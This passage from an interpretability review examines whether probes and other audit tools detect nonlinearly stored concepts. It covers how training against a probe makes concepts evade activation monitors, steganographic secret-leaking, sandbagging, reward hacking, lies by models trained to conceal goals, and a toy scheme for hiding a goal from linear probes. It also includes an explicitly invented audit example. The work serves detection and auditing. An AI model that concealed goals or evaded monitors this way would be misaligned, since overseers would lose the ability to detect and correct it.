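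Liu and Chen's results for unmodified models are more reassuring. They limited later MLP neurons to their normal ranges and measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. By this test, none of the successful full patches relied mainly on neurons outside those ranges. However, the test caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Nonlinear codes also depend on combinations of ordinary values, so this limitation matters when a researcher is looking for such a code.

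A better test for a nonlinear channel would combine patching with the linear erasure from the previous section. In the counting network, a researcher could fit LEACE to the object patches at a middle layer, which would remove at most 9 of their 768 dimensions because there are ten possible counts. The researcher would then run a one-object image twice, once with its own erased object patches and once with erased patches of the same object from a two-object image. The runs would otherwise be identical at that layer, so copies of the count at other positions could not explain a difference between the runs.

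If the answer still followed the source image across many pairs, and did not change when the source and target had the same count, the later layers would be using information about the count that a linear probe cannot detect. The patches might still hold only information that later layers combine to compute the count, such as separate traces of nearby objects. To show that the network had already computed the count and stored it nonlinearly, the researcher would have to find where an earlier layer computes it.

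## Training pressure, concealed goals and hidden messages

Developers can use a probe during training by penalising a network whenever the probe detects an unwanted concept. Training then favours any change that lowers the penalty, even if it keeps the concept in a form the probe no longer detects. In a toy network, and in an image model whose activations researchers kept editing, the concept survived in a nonlinear form. In the language models tested so far, the concept has mostly stayed linearly readable, though often along a different direction.

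### Penalising a concept inside a network

The most detailed study of this question comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, whose toy network appeared in the section on theory. Fel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of penalty. A penalty on *expression* makes a model produce less of something, such as harmful text. A penalty on *reliance* lets the model represent a concept but stops its answer from depending on that concept. For example, a model that screens résumés might register an applicant's gender without letting it affect the score.

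They tested reliance penalties on images of birds. In the 2,066 training images, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the labels gave the network no reason to use the bird instead of the background. After ordinary training, the image model DINOv2 was right on only 51.6% of its worst group of test images, where the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. Fel and colleagues then estimated a background direction $v$ from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and added a penalty to the training loss $\mathcal{R}$:

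$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{R} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[(v^\top \nabla s(z))^2\right]$$

Here $z$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $s(z)$ is the score that the later layers compute from it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient measures how much the score changes when the activation moves along $v$, so the penalty is zero if moving along $v$ has no effect. At the last layer, penalties of this kind raised accuracy on the worst group to between 93% and 97.7%.

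### Three things that can happen to the concept

The background can *move to another direction*. When Fel and colleagues kept $v$ fixed throughout training, the network began to encode the background along a direction that the penalty did not cover. Their analysis of a linear network explains why this happens so quickly. Removing a useful feature leaves an error that correlates with it, and this error immediately pushes earlier layers to write the feature into directions that later layers already read. When they recomputed $v$ every 50 training steps, the penalty followed the background as its direction changed, and accuracy on the worst group rose from about 85% to 95%.

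Training can also remove information about the background from the layer, as happened with a variant of the penalty that multiplies the gradient by $v^\top z$, the activation's position along $v$. The network can bring that product to zero by ignoring the background or by no longer encoding it. The average activations for land and water images of the same type of bird merged, and both the original linear probe and a newly trained nonlinear probe failed to detect the background.

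Finally, the background can persist in *second-order statistics*, which describe how the activations vary rather than their averages. Fel and colleagues found this when they erased the background at an intermediate layer of DINOv2 while the whole network kept training. After LEACE, the original linear probe had an AUROC of 0.44 at that layer and a newly trained one 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. The two classes had the same mean activation but varied in different directions, which a quadratic probe can detect. Projecting out the background direction also left this kind of information.

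None of the penalties for relying on the linear form had this effect at the same layer, where the original linear probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The nonlinear form appeared when the researchers instead kept removing the linear one.

It is also unclear how much of the nonlinear information came from training. In the toy network, a small neural network probe could recover the erased feature with an $R^2$ of 0.98 right after the first erasure, before the network could adapt through training. This is because a linear eraser leaves behind the product of two features, the by-product described earlier. Even in untrained toy networks, the probe's $R^2$ was 0.94–0.95.

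Repeated erasure strengthened this trace and trained the next block of the network to use it. In five runs where the researchers recomputed the eraser every 20 steps, the nonlinear part grew from 8–9% of the activation's typical size to 27–29%, and the network's accuracy after a fresh erasure returned to within half a percentage point of the best possible. In the single run described earlier, erasing every 20 steps was too infrequent to produce a nonlinear code, so the longest interval that works depends on the network and its training.

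### Five levels of monitoring

"The probe stopped working" could describe any of these outcomes. Fel and colleagues therefore propose five levels of monitoring, each of which keeps less of the original monitor:

1. **Reuse the linear probe.** The direction, layer and model all stay the same. If this works, the concept is still where it was.
2. **Refit a linear probe.** A new linear probe at the same layer can find a concept that has moved to another direction.
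3. **Refit a nonlinear probe.** At the same layer, this can find a concept that survives only in a nonlinear form.
4. **Probe a different layer.** The concept may be readable before the layer where training acted on it, or after a later layer has decoded it.
5. **Use a different model.** A separate model judges the input or output. This can catch bad behaviour, but it does not establish that the concept is readable inside the original model.

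They applied these levels to three experiments on language models. In the first, they penalised reliance on sycophancy during preference training. Without the penalty, this training made OLMo 3 7B more likely to change its answer when a user objected. In the second, Qwen3.5-9B solved number puzzles and could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, while penalties based on a probe nearly eliminated cheating. In the third, they penalised harmful answers in Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed.

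| Experiment | Original probe, before | Original probe, after | Refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Cheating, gradient through the probe | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Cheating, no gradient through the probe | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, gradient through the probe | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

The cheating scores are balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), and the others are AUROC. The original probe failed mainly when the training gradient passed through it. Training can then lower the probe's score by changing the activations for a given text. If the score is used only in the reward, training mostly changes which texts the model produces.

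Refitting a linear probe was enough to detect the information again in all three experiments. The harmfulness experiment also tested directly for a nonlinear code. After 400 updates, the original probe on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes scored 0.83–0.87 across layers, and a nonlinear probe added only 0.02–0.04, about the same as in a model trained without the penalty. The direction representing harmfulness had changed at many layers, but there was little sign that the representation had become nonlinear. The harmfulness results come from one run per setting, and Fel and colleagues leave open whether concepts stay as readable in the largest models.

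Other researchers have found that models can come to evade activation monitors, so a developer who trains against a probe needs a separate way to check the result.

All the refitted probes depended on labelled examples, which the researchers had because they knew which answers were harmful and which attempts opened the forbidden file. Someone who suspects a concealed goal but cannot tell when the model is pursuing it has no labels for refitting a probe.

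### Would probing every layer catch a nonlinear code?

Gorton argues that linear readers cannot use nonlinear features. Since a transformer's last step is linear, this suggests using a linear probe at every layer as a defence. If a nonlinear code has to become linear before it can affect the output, one of those probes should find it.

Some evidence supports this. In the bird experiment, both the original and the refitted linear probe worked again within two layers of the LEACE edit. However, the probes have to be retrained at each layer. In the harmfulness experiment, training against a probe at layer 19 also damaged the original probes from about layer 6 onwards.

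But only the token scores have to be linear, and what they express may be the action that follows from a goal instead of the goal itself. Suppose $g$ is $+1$ when a model is pursuing a hidden goal and $-1$ when it isn't, and $s$ is $+1$ when it has an opportunity to act on the goal. The model stores $g$ in the two-bit code, as $b = ag$ next to an unrelated bit $a$. Two hidden units can then compute the action directly:

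$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+s-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b+s-2)$$

This sum is 1 when $g$ and $s$ are both $+1$, and 0 otherwise. The model never has to write $g$ itself along a direction. If $a$ is balanced and independent of the rest, then on inputs without an opportunity, a linear probe for $g$ does no better than a constant guess at any layer. On inputs with an opportunity, the probe succeeds after this layer, when the action is already determined.

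Probing every layer could still be useful in this example, since an auditor might be able to stop the action before the model outputs it. But an auditor who tested only harmless situations would find nothing. The example shows that such an arrangement is possible, not that any trained model has learned it. Other hidden units that mixed $a$ and $b$ would also tend to expose the code.

Linear probes can miss a concept even in the final activation, though it affects the output. Choosing the highest-scoring token is a nonlinear step, so the choice can reveal the concept anyway, as with the four-way classifier described earlier. The every-layer argument is therefore strongest when the concept corresponds directly to a difference between token scores, such as whether the model will answer "yes" or "no".

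Probes learn from differences between activations, and a goal may also leave no differences for them to learn from. A goal built into the weights might affect how the model processes every input in the same way, or it might affect only rare inputs and not be represented in the activations for the rest.

### Messages hidden in text

A model can hide a message in ordinary-looking text through its choice of words, a form of steganography. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) tested whether linear probes could detect models fine-tuned to leak a four-letter secret from the prompt in this way. It compared these models with the original models on 1,000 secrets, in a style of prompt not used in the fine-tuning.

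If the defender knew how the secret was encoded, linear probes on the last layer could recover 95–100% of the message's bits in most of the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60% in the original models. One of the four encoding schemes was an exception. A second kind of probe was designed to recover a numerical representation of the secret's letters without knowledge of the encoding. It also did better on the fine-tuned models, though the difference was less clear for one fully fine-tuned version of Ministral 8B.

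When a quarter of the fine-tuning data consisted of ordinary instructions, probes still read at least 96% of the bits in 15 of 16 combinations of model, training method and encoding. As a control, Westphal and colleagues scrambled the message so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. The bit probes then beat the original model in only three of eight cases, but the probes for the secret itself still worked except on the fully fine-tuned Ministral.

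In the middle layers, the bit probes generally did no better on the fine-tuned models than on the originals. The bits could have been stored nonlinearly there, but a simpler explanation is that the model had not yet computed them. The secret was in the prompt, and the model needed each bit only when it chose the next word. The failures in the scrambled control may likewise mean that some models never learned the scrambled code. Training nonlinear probes at the same layers and checking how accurately each model produced its message would help distinguish these explanations.

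The experiment is good evidence that this kind of fine-tuning usually leaves a linear trace close to the output. It is weaker evidence that a defender could find an unknown message, because the researchers knew each secret and could use it to train their probes. They also warn that future training methods might avoid linear probes.

### Probes that detect the wording

To judge whether a failed probe is evidence of a hidden goal, it helps to know what successful probes were detecting. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) studied probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts that asked for it or reasoning that mentioned it, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

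The paper also trained models to show a behaviour without ever putting it into words. On these models, probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, which is close to chance, compared with 0.89. Something in the sandbagging model's activations must still lead it to underperform, so the model may be using information that is not linearly decodable. It is also possible that the model represents sandbagging linearly and the probe fails because it learned to detect incriminating words. Finding out whether the encoding is nonlinear would require comparing linear and nonlinear probes trained on the silent models themselves.

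*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. When the researchers removed the most predictive words, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The information was still in the activations, which separated the two groups along the probe's direction but in the opposite order, so the probe ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Reversing its sign would give an AUROC above 0.90.

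### Models trained to conceal a goal

Some audits use models trained to pursue a goal and deny it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 such models at the UK's AI Security Institute. One group translated text on the assumption that the user was female, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the behaviour it was denying.

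The researchers compared two activation probes, one that read the model's answer and one that read its "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had just lied. When ordinary models lied because a prompt told them to, the probes' median balanced accuracy was 0.85 and 0.81. On models trained to conceal something, it was 0.52 and 0.65. AUROC fell less, to 0.75 for both. The probes therefore still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but many lies no longer crossed the threshold for flagging a lie, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations.

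It is also hard to tell whether a model trained to deny something is lying. It may have learned the denial as a reflex, or come to believe it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven earlier families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. So when a probe detects no hidden belief in one of these models, that result may be correct.

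In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) later tested seven of these concealment behaviours and one of their own with a better-trained probe. They trained the probe, a small transformer that read several tokens at six layers, on about 153,000 examples of statements that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. Without access to a model's written reasoning, the probe had to distinguish the model's denials of its real goal from its denials of goals it did not have. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that concealed an assumption about gender, and 0.63 for one that underperformed on maths.

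These results suggest that the earlier probes missed information that was present, but they do not show whether that information was linear, because the new probe was highly nonlinear. As a simpler baseline, the researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and measured how much more likely it was to admit a lie than to deny one. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe. For one-word answers, the measure is the difference between two token scores, which is a weighted sum of the normalised final activation. In most of these models, a linear readout already in the network could therefore detect the concealment about as well as the expressive probe.

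Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained their own model, which secretly promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but behaved normally towards free users. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies with a false alarm rate of 2%, but it caught only 2% of the lies when the model gave the same denial to free users. The researchers suggest that the goal was inactive with free users. If so, a nonlinear probe would have had no more to detect than a linear one, and an auditor would have to trigger the goal before probing for it.

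The maths model may be a similar case. Once the researchers put an example of its underperformance into the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and asked an AI agent to identify each model's behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied text prompts and did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58%. Among the tools that used activations, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles, which describe activations in words, helped with some models, as did steering towards confession. On the models with the strongest training against confession, tools that used activations made the agent less successful on average.

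The agent sometimes overlooked evidence that was there, so that failure does not necessarily mean the hidden behaviours were hard to find in the activations. For example, one model secretly wrote programs that passed only the specific tests it was given. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, yet the agent did not work out what the model was doing. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test linear probes, so their results provide little evidence about nonlinear storage.

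### Concealment in released models

Researchers planted all the goals and messages described so far. Hollinsworth and colleagues also studied falsehoods that came from the developers' own training. They asked released Chinese models 90 politically sensitive questions and had another model judge which answers were false. On every model except the smallest, all four kinds of probe, including a combination of linear probes from several layers, distinguished false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The false and truthful answers also differed in wording, which may explain some of this success.

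They also instructed large released models to carry out a hidden side task while working as agents. On most of the larger models, linear and nonlinear probes scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another. On Kimi K3, the combined linear probes scored 0.89, comparable MLP probes 0.94, and the two kinds of probe that read several layers and tokens together 0.98, so the linear probes still detected most of what the others did. Some of the information might be stored nonlinearly, but the larger probes could also have scored higher by combining weak linear signals or computing the answer themselves.

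## How to audit what later layers use

When a larger probe outperforms a linear one, as on Kimi K3, an auditor needs to find out whether the network's later layers could extract the same information and, if so, whether they do. Researchers have methods for testing both, but each can give a false positive if the auditor's tool performs computation that the network does not.

### Probes shaped like the component that reads

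A component's form limits what it can extract, so under the *architectural bottleneck principle* of Pimentel and colleagues, a probe has the same form as the component that reads the activation. For a network's last step, a weighted sum followed by a softmax, this is an ordinary linear probe. For an MLP layer, it is a small network with as many hidden units as the layer has, and for an attention head, it is a probe that scores pairs of token positions.

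They built the attention-shaped probe to recover dependency trees, which link each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb. If $r_i$ is BERT's activation for word $i$, the probe computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top Q\, r_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}$$

just as a head computes its attention weights, except that the key and query matrices $K$ and $Q$ are newly trained. The probability of a tree $t$ is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of that product over all possible trees:

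$$q(t \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in t} w_{ij}}{\sum_{t'} \prod_{(i,j)\in t'} w_{ij}}$$

A ten-word sentence has a billion possible trees, so the researchers computed the sum with a determinant formula instead of listing them.

The probe extracted 28.0 of 31.2 bits from BERT, and 27.7 and 25.5 bits from the related models ALBERT and RoBERTa. It did not find most of this information in an untrained network of the same design, so training had put the trees into a form that a head can use. Forcing $K$ and $Q$ to be identical reduced the amount extracted from BERT by 5 bits, because the score from word $i$ to word $j$ must then equal the score from $j$ to $i$, although dependencies run in only one direction. This raised the shortfall from 3.2 bits, equivalent to choosing between about nine equally likely trees, to 8.2 bits, equivalent to choosing between nearly 300. An auditor using the more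 constrained probe would have badly underestimated what a head can extract.

BERT's own heads, however, do not compute such trees. Different heads may each track a few kinds of link, so BERT may still use grammar when it computes attention. But when a component-shaped probe succeeds, that is only evidence of possible use. Failure can be more informative, because if no weights of that form can extract a concept, the component is not extracting it. This conclusion holds only if the probe had enough training data to find the best weights.

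### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

Testing whether later layers use information requires interventions, and *causal abstraction* is a systematic way to do them. The researcher writes down an algorithm the network might implement, including its intermediate variables, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

A plausible algorithm for two-digit addition adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if the result is above 9, and adds the carry to the sum of the tens digits. For 27 + 64 the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11 the carry is 0. If the algorithm runs on 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, it outputs 81. A network that implements this algorithm should also output 81 when a researcher copies its carry from the 18 + 11 run into the 27 + 64 run.

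The researcher first has to find the carry in the activation. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, uses gradient descent for this. It writes the activation $h$ in new coordinates $z = Rh$, where $R$ is a rotation, and assigns the first $k$ of them to the variable. The training loop is:

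1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record both activations at the chosen layer.
2. Rotate both, and replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Rotate the result back and run the remaining layers on it.
4. Adjust $R$ so that the output moves towards the algorithm's prediction.

The network's weights stay frozen. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of new input pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that all the swaps have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. The researcher must choose $k$ in advance, although a version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns $k$.

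A perfect score does not show that the network has computed the variable. In the original paper, DAS found perfect alignments for two variables, one for whether two inputs were equal and one for whether one word entails another. Unlike the equality coordinates, the entailment coordinates split into separate parts for the identity of each word. They held the inputs to the relation, which later layers could still combine.

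Rotations also cannot isolate a concept in some nonlinear codes. In the two-bit code $b = ac$, DAS can transfer the concept $c$ by copying both coordinates, but this also transfers the unrelated bit $a$, which matters if another part of the network uses $a$. The nonlinear map $(a, b) \to (a, ab)$ puts $c$ on its own axis. Swapping that coordinate and mapping back changes $c$ without changing $a$.

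*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, there was no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. But most searches had used linear maps, which is a good reason to allow nonlinear maps in an audit.

### The nonlinear representation dilemma

If the map can be any invertible function, the test stops meaning anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network under five assumptions:

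- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them;
- the network solves the task.

Addition illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a network adds correctly but has no carry variable. Since each addition problem has its own activation, a map can in effect identify the problem, compute the carry, and store it on one coordinate, with the remaining information on the others. After a swap, the coordinates describe something no real input produces, such as "27 + 64 with a carry of 0". The inverse map can send these coordinates to any unused activation from which the network outputs 81. Such an activation is available because the inputs are countable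 and the activations are not. The network then passes the test perfectly, but only because the map computed the carry.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, and it might not be learnable from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as maps. In one task, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothesised variable recorded whether the two names came in the same order the second time. The maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task. In a 410-million-parameter model that began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every step, including before training. On a small untrained network for comparing pairs of vectors, the most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy.

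Learned maps have limits. One algorithm for the comparison task stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small. The map for the language models failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, presumably because it had learned how to make the model output particular names.

That failure suggests that the most useful safeguard is to test the map on content it has never been trained on, not just on new combinations of familiar content. A second safeguard is to fit the same map to an untrained copy of the network. If it scores just as well there, its score on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the variable. A researcher can also report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance,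 and simpler nonlinear maps became sufficient. This pattern is consistent with the model gradually learning to represent the variable in a simple form. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. The dilemma in their title is that a linear map may miss a nonlinear variable, but a flexible map may fit one that the network doesn't represent.

### False matches with linear maps

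Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an absurd rule of English in which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" takes a plural one. A competent language model does not follow this rule, but a search can make it appear to.

Suppose a coordinate $g$ records the subject's gender, $-1$ for "man" and $+1$ for "woman", and no later layer reads it. Another coordinate, $n$, determines the verb, which is singular below 0 and plural above. All the subjects are singular, so $n = -1$. If DAS swaps along a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the gender axis, copying from "woman" to "man" moves $n$ by

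$$2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta = \sin 2\theta$$

This is at most 1, which only brings $n$ to the threshold. A general linear map such as $(g, n) \to (g,\, n-g)$ can move $n$ further. Swapping its first coordinate moves $n$ by 2, to $+1$, which makes the verb plural. The search has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output.

The experiments are consistent with this. On Pythia 1B, rotations had some effect, and a map that could also stretch and shear two coordinates had a much stronger one. The same map found the carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations had failed. This result looked more credible because a published benchmark had included the carry as a plausible hypothesis. But when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions the map found, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before and about the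 same after deleting two random dimensions. This is strong evidence that the model ignored the dimensions the map found, but not proof, because networks can compensate for deletions.

The researchers could also use the carry coordinate to change the answer by amounts other than 10. An auditor can turn this into a control by running the same search for an algorithm that the network surely does not implement. If that algorithm scores as well as the proposed one, neither score is good evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

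### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

Every method so far tests a concept that the auditor has already named. To find a goal that nobody has thought of, an auditor needs a method that doesn't need the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, can be used for this. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it.

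A sparse autoencoder may not give a nonlinearly stored concept its own feature. For the two-bit code, it could learn features for the stored bits or for each of the four combinations of $a$ and $b$. If it learned the combinations, the auditor would have to notice that the concept is present whenever either of two of those features is active.

A code could also lie in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and standard scores can hide how large that part is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous values cause most of the variance in the residual stream to lie along one direction. If that direction accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

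$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside that direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, this factor is about 890. The autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Standard autoencoders missed between 12% and 33% of this variance across the tested models. The XORs that Marks found in LLaMA-2-13B varied little compared with the features they combined, and a concept like that could easily be in the variance an autoencoder misses.

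The features that seemed most important were often not reproducible either. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart when Delisle and Tan trained a second autoencoder from a different random start. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards made 73% to 99.5% of the top features recur in the affected models.

Some researchers call the unexplained remainder "dark matter", but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that published figures for it measure different things. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits a sparse autoencoder's error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a nonlinear part. New autoencoders trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well, and the features they found were less interpretable. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders specialised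 for medical text left a smaller error, but a larger share of it was nonlinear.

The autoencoder's encoder is nonlinear, so it can make errors that no linear function predicts even if the network gives every concept its own direction. The nonlinear part is therefore not a measure of nonlinear storage.

### Models that describe activations in words

Another approach is to train one language model to answer questions about another's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) did this by putting placeholder tokens in the first model's prompt and adding the second model's activations at those positions. The training tasks included classification, predicting the surrounding text and answering questions about the system prompt.

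Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that does not need a question. A verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both models are first trained on activations paired with summaries of the preceding text, because training was unstable without this step. Anthropic tested the method on a model with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors without access to the training data identified the motivation 12–15% of the time with the method and less than 3% of the time without it.

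Because the reader is a whole language model, it could in principle decode a nonlinear code. But like a powerful probe, it may work out the answer itself. An oracle may partly reconstruct the input text from the activation and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found tasks on which the descriptions added nothing to what the reader could get from the text directly. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list this among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate, along with vague and invented answers. Their training improvements made oracles more convenient but only slightly more capable.

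In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) designed tests with this problem in mind, asking Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text, so the descriptions revealed something it did not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone. An auditor should therefore compare a description with what the best available model can infer from the transcript.

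An oracle's failure to name a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to give clues to a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time in the clearest setting, and one trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time. An oracle trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time, even though linear probes could still decode the word inside the oracle.

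Natural language autoencoders can fail to mention a concept for a different reason. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a description of the two-bit code that gives $a$ and $b$ allows a perfect reconstruction without mentioning $c$. Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first 100 training steps, descriptions became less informative about a book's period and the methods behind a mathematical answer, although reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training replaces information that contributes little to the reconstruction.

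The descriptions can also be false, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and try to confirm findings by independent methods. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by briefly rewarding accuracy at the end of training, but rewarding it throughout training made the descriptions vague. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence tends to be too high, which makes asking how sure it is less useful.

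A description also does not establish what later layers use. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method raised the score on this test. They also cite a study in which several activation-based tools, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Descriptions are best used to suggest concepts, which the auditor can then label and test.

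### An audit in order

An auditor who has a candidate concept and labelled examples can combine these methods, starting with the most ordinary explanations and the tests that take the least effort. The early steps resemble the monitoring levels of Fel and colleagues.

1. Relabel and refit. Retrain the linear probe with plenty of data, at several layers and token positions. Compare the class means, and train separate linear probes within groups of inputs in case the label is a product of other features.
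2. Move from a linear probe to a quadratic one, and then to one shaped like the component that reads the activation. Test each on new content. Train the same probe on arbitrary labels, on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network.
3. Read the neighbouring layers with linear probes. An earlier layer may reveal where the network computed the concept. A later layer may have decoded it, but a comparison with random weights is needed, since any layer that mixes its inputs can make a product readable.
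4. Intervene. Swap the suspected code between runs, and include swaps that change the code's parts but not the concept. Then remove the code and check whether the behaviour changes, which guards against false matches like the carry variable.
5. Check selectivity. Use separately trained validation probes, as Canby and colleagues did, to see whether the edit changed the concept and left alone anything else that could affect the behaviour.

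This example and its numbers are invented. A company uses a language model to decide on refunds, and auditors suspect that it favours the company's employees. They write 20,000 requests in matched pairs that differ only in whether the customer mentions working there. Half the pairs are phrased as questions and half as statements. The model approves 82% of employees' requests and 55% of the others, so it uses the information about employment somewhere. But a linear monitor at the last token after layer 12 does not detect that information.

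| Test | Invented result | What the auditors may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted linear probe, layer 12 | 51% accuracy; class means no further apart than with shuffled labels | Employment is not linearly readable there |
| Linear probes within groups by topic, amount and language | At most 54% | None of these features explains the failure |
| Quadratic probe | 95%; 91% on new ways of mentioning employment | The activation carries information about employment |
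| Quadratic probe, shuffled labels | 50% | Memorisation does not explain the score |
| Quadratic probe, untrained network | 53% | Training produced this format |
| MLP probe with layer 13's dimensions | 96% | Layer 13's MLP could extract employment |
| Linear probe after layer 13 | 93%; 64% if layer 13 has random weights | Layer 13 decodes it far better than random mixing would |

The raw-input control does not help here, because the customer's message mentions employment and a probe given the whole message succeeds easily. The quadratic probe might still be working out employment from words that attention has copied to the last token.

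To rule this out, the auditors examine the quadratic probe and find that it depends on only two directions. One encodes the phrasing, $a$, which is $+1$ for questions and $-1$ for statements. The other encodes $b = ac$, where $c$ is $+1$ for employees and $-1$ for everyone else. The auditors had not thought to group the requests by phrasing. When they train separate linear probes for questions and statements, the probes predict employment with 95% accuracy, in opposite directions.

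They then look for the layer that wrote $b$. After the attention part of layer 9, a linear probe at the last token predicts employment with 94% accuracy. After that layer's MLP, accuracy falls to 51% and $b$ has appeared. So the network had already computed employment before the MLP put it into a nonlinear form. Without this result, the auditors could say only that layer 12 held enough information for later layers to compute employment.

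For the intervention, they take requests from customers who are not employees and replace the two coordinates at layer 12:

| Edit at layer 12 | What changes | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 55% |
| Coordinates from an employee's request, same phrasing | $b$ and therefore $c$ | 79% |
| Coordinates from another non-employee's request, opposite phrasing | $a$ and $b$, but not $c$ | 56% |
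| Two random directions from an employee's request | Unrelated content | 55% |

Later layers respond to the product of the two coordinates. Employees' approval rate is 27 points higher than other customers', and the swap reproduces 24 of those points. To check that the model relies on this code in normal operation, the auditors set both coordinates to their averages in every request. The gap shrinks from 27 points to 4, while the same edit to two random directions leaves it at 26. If the gap had stayed near 27 points, the auditors would have shown only that the code can control the decision, not that the model relies on it.

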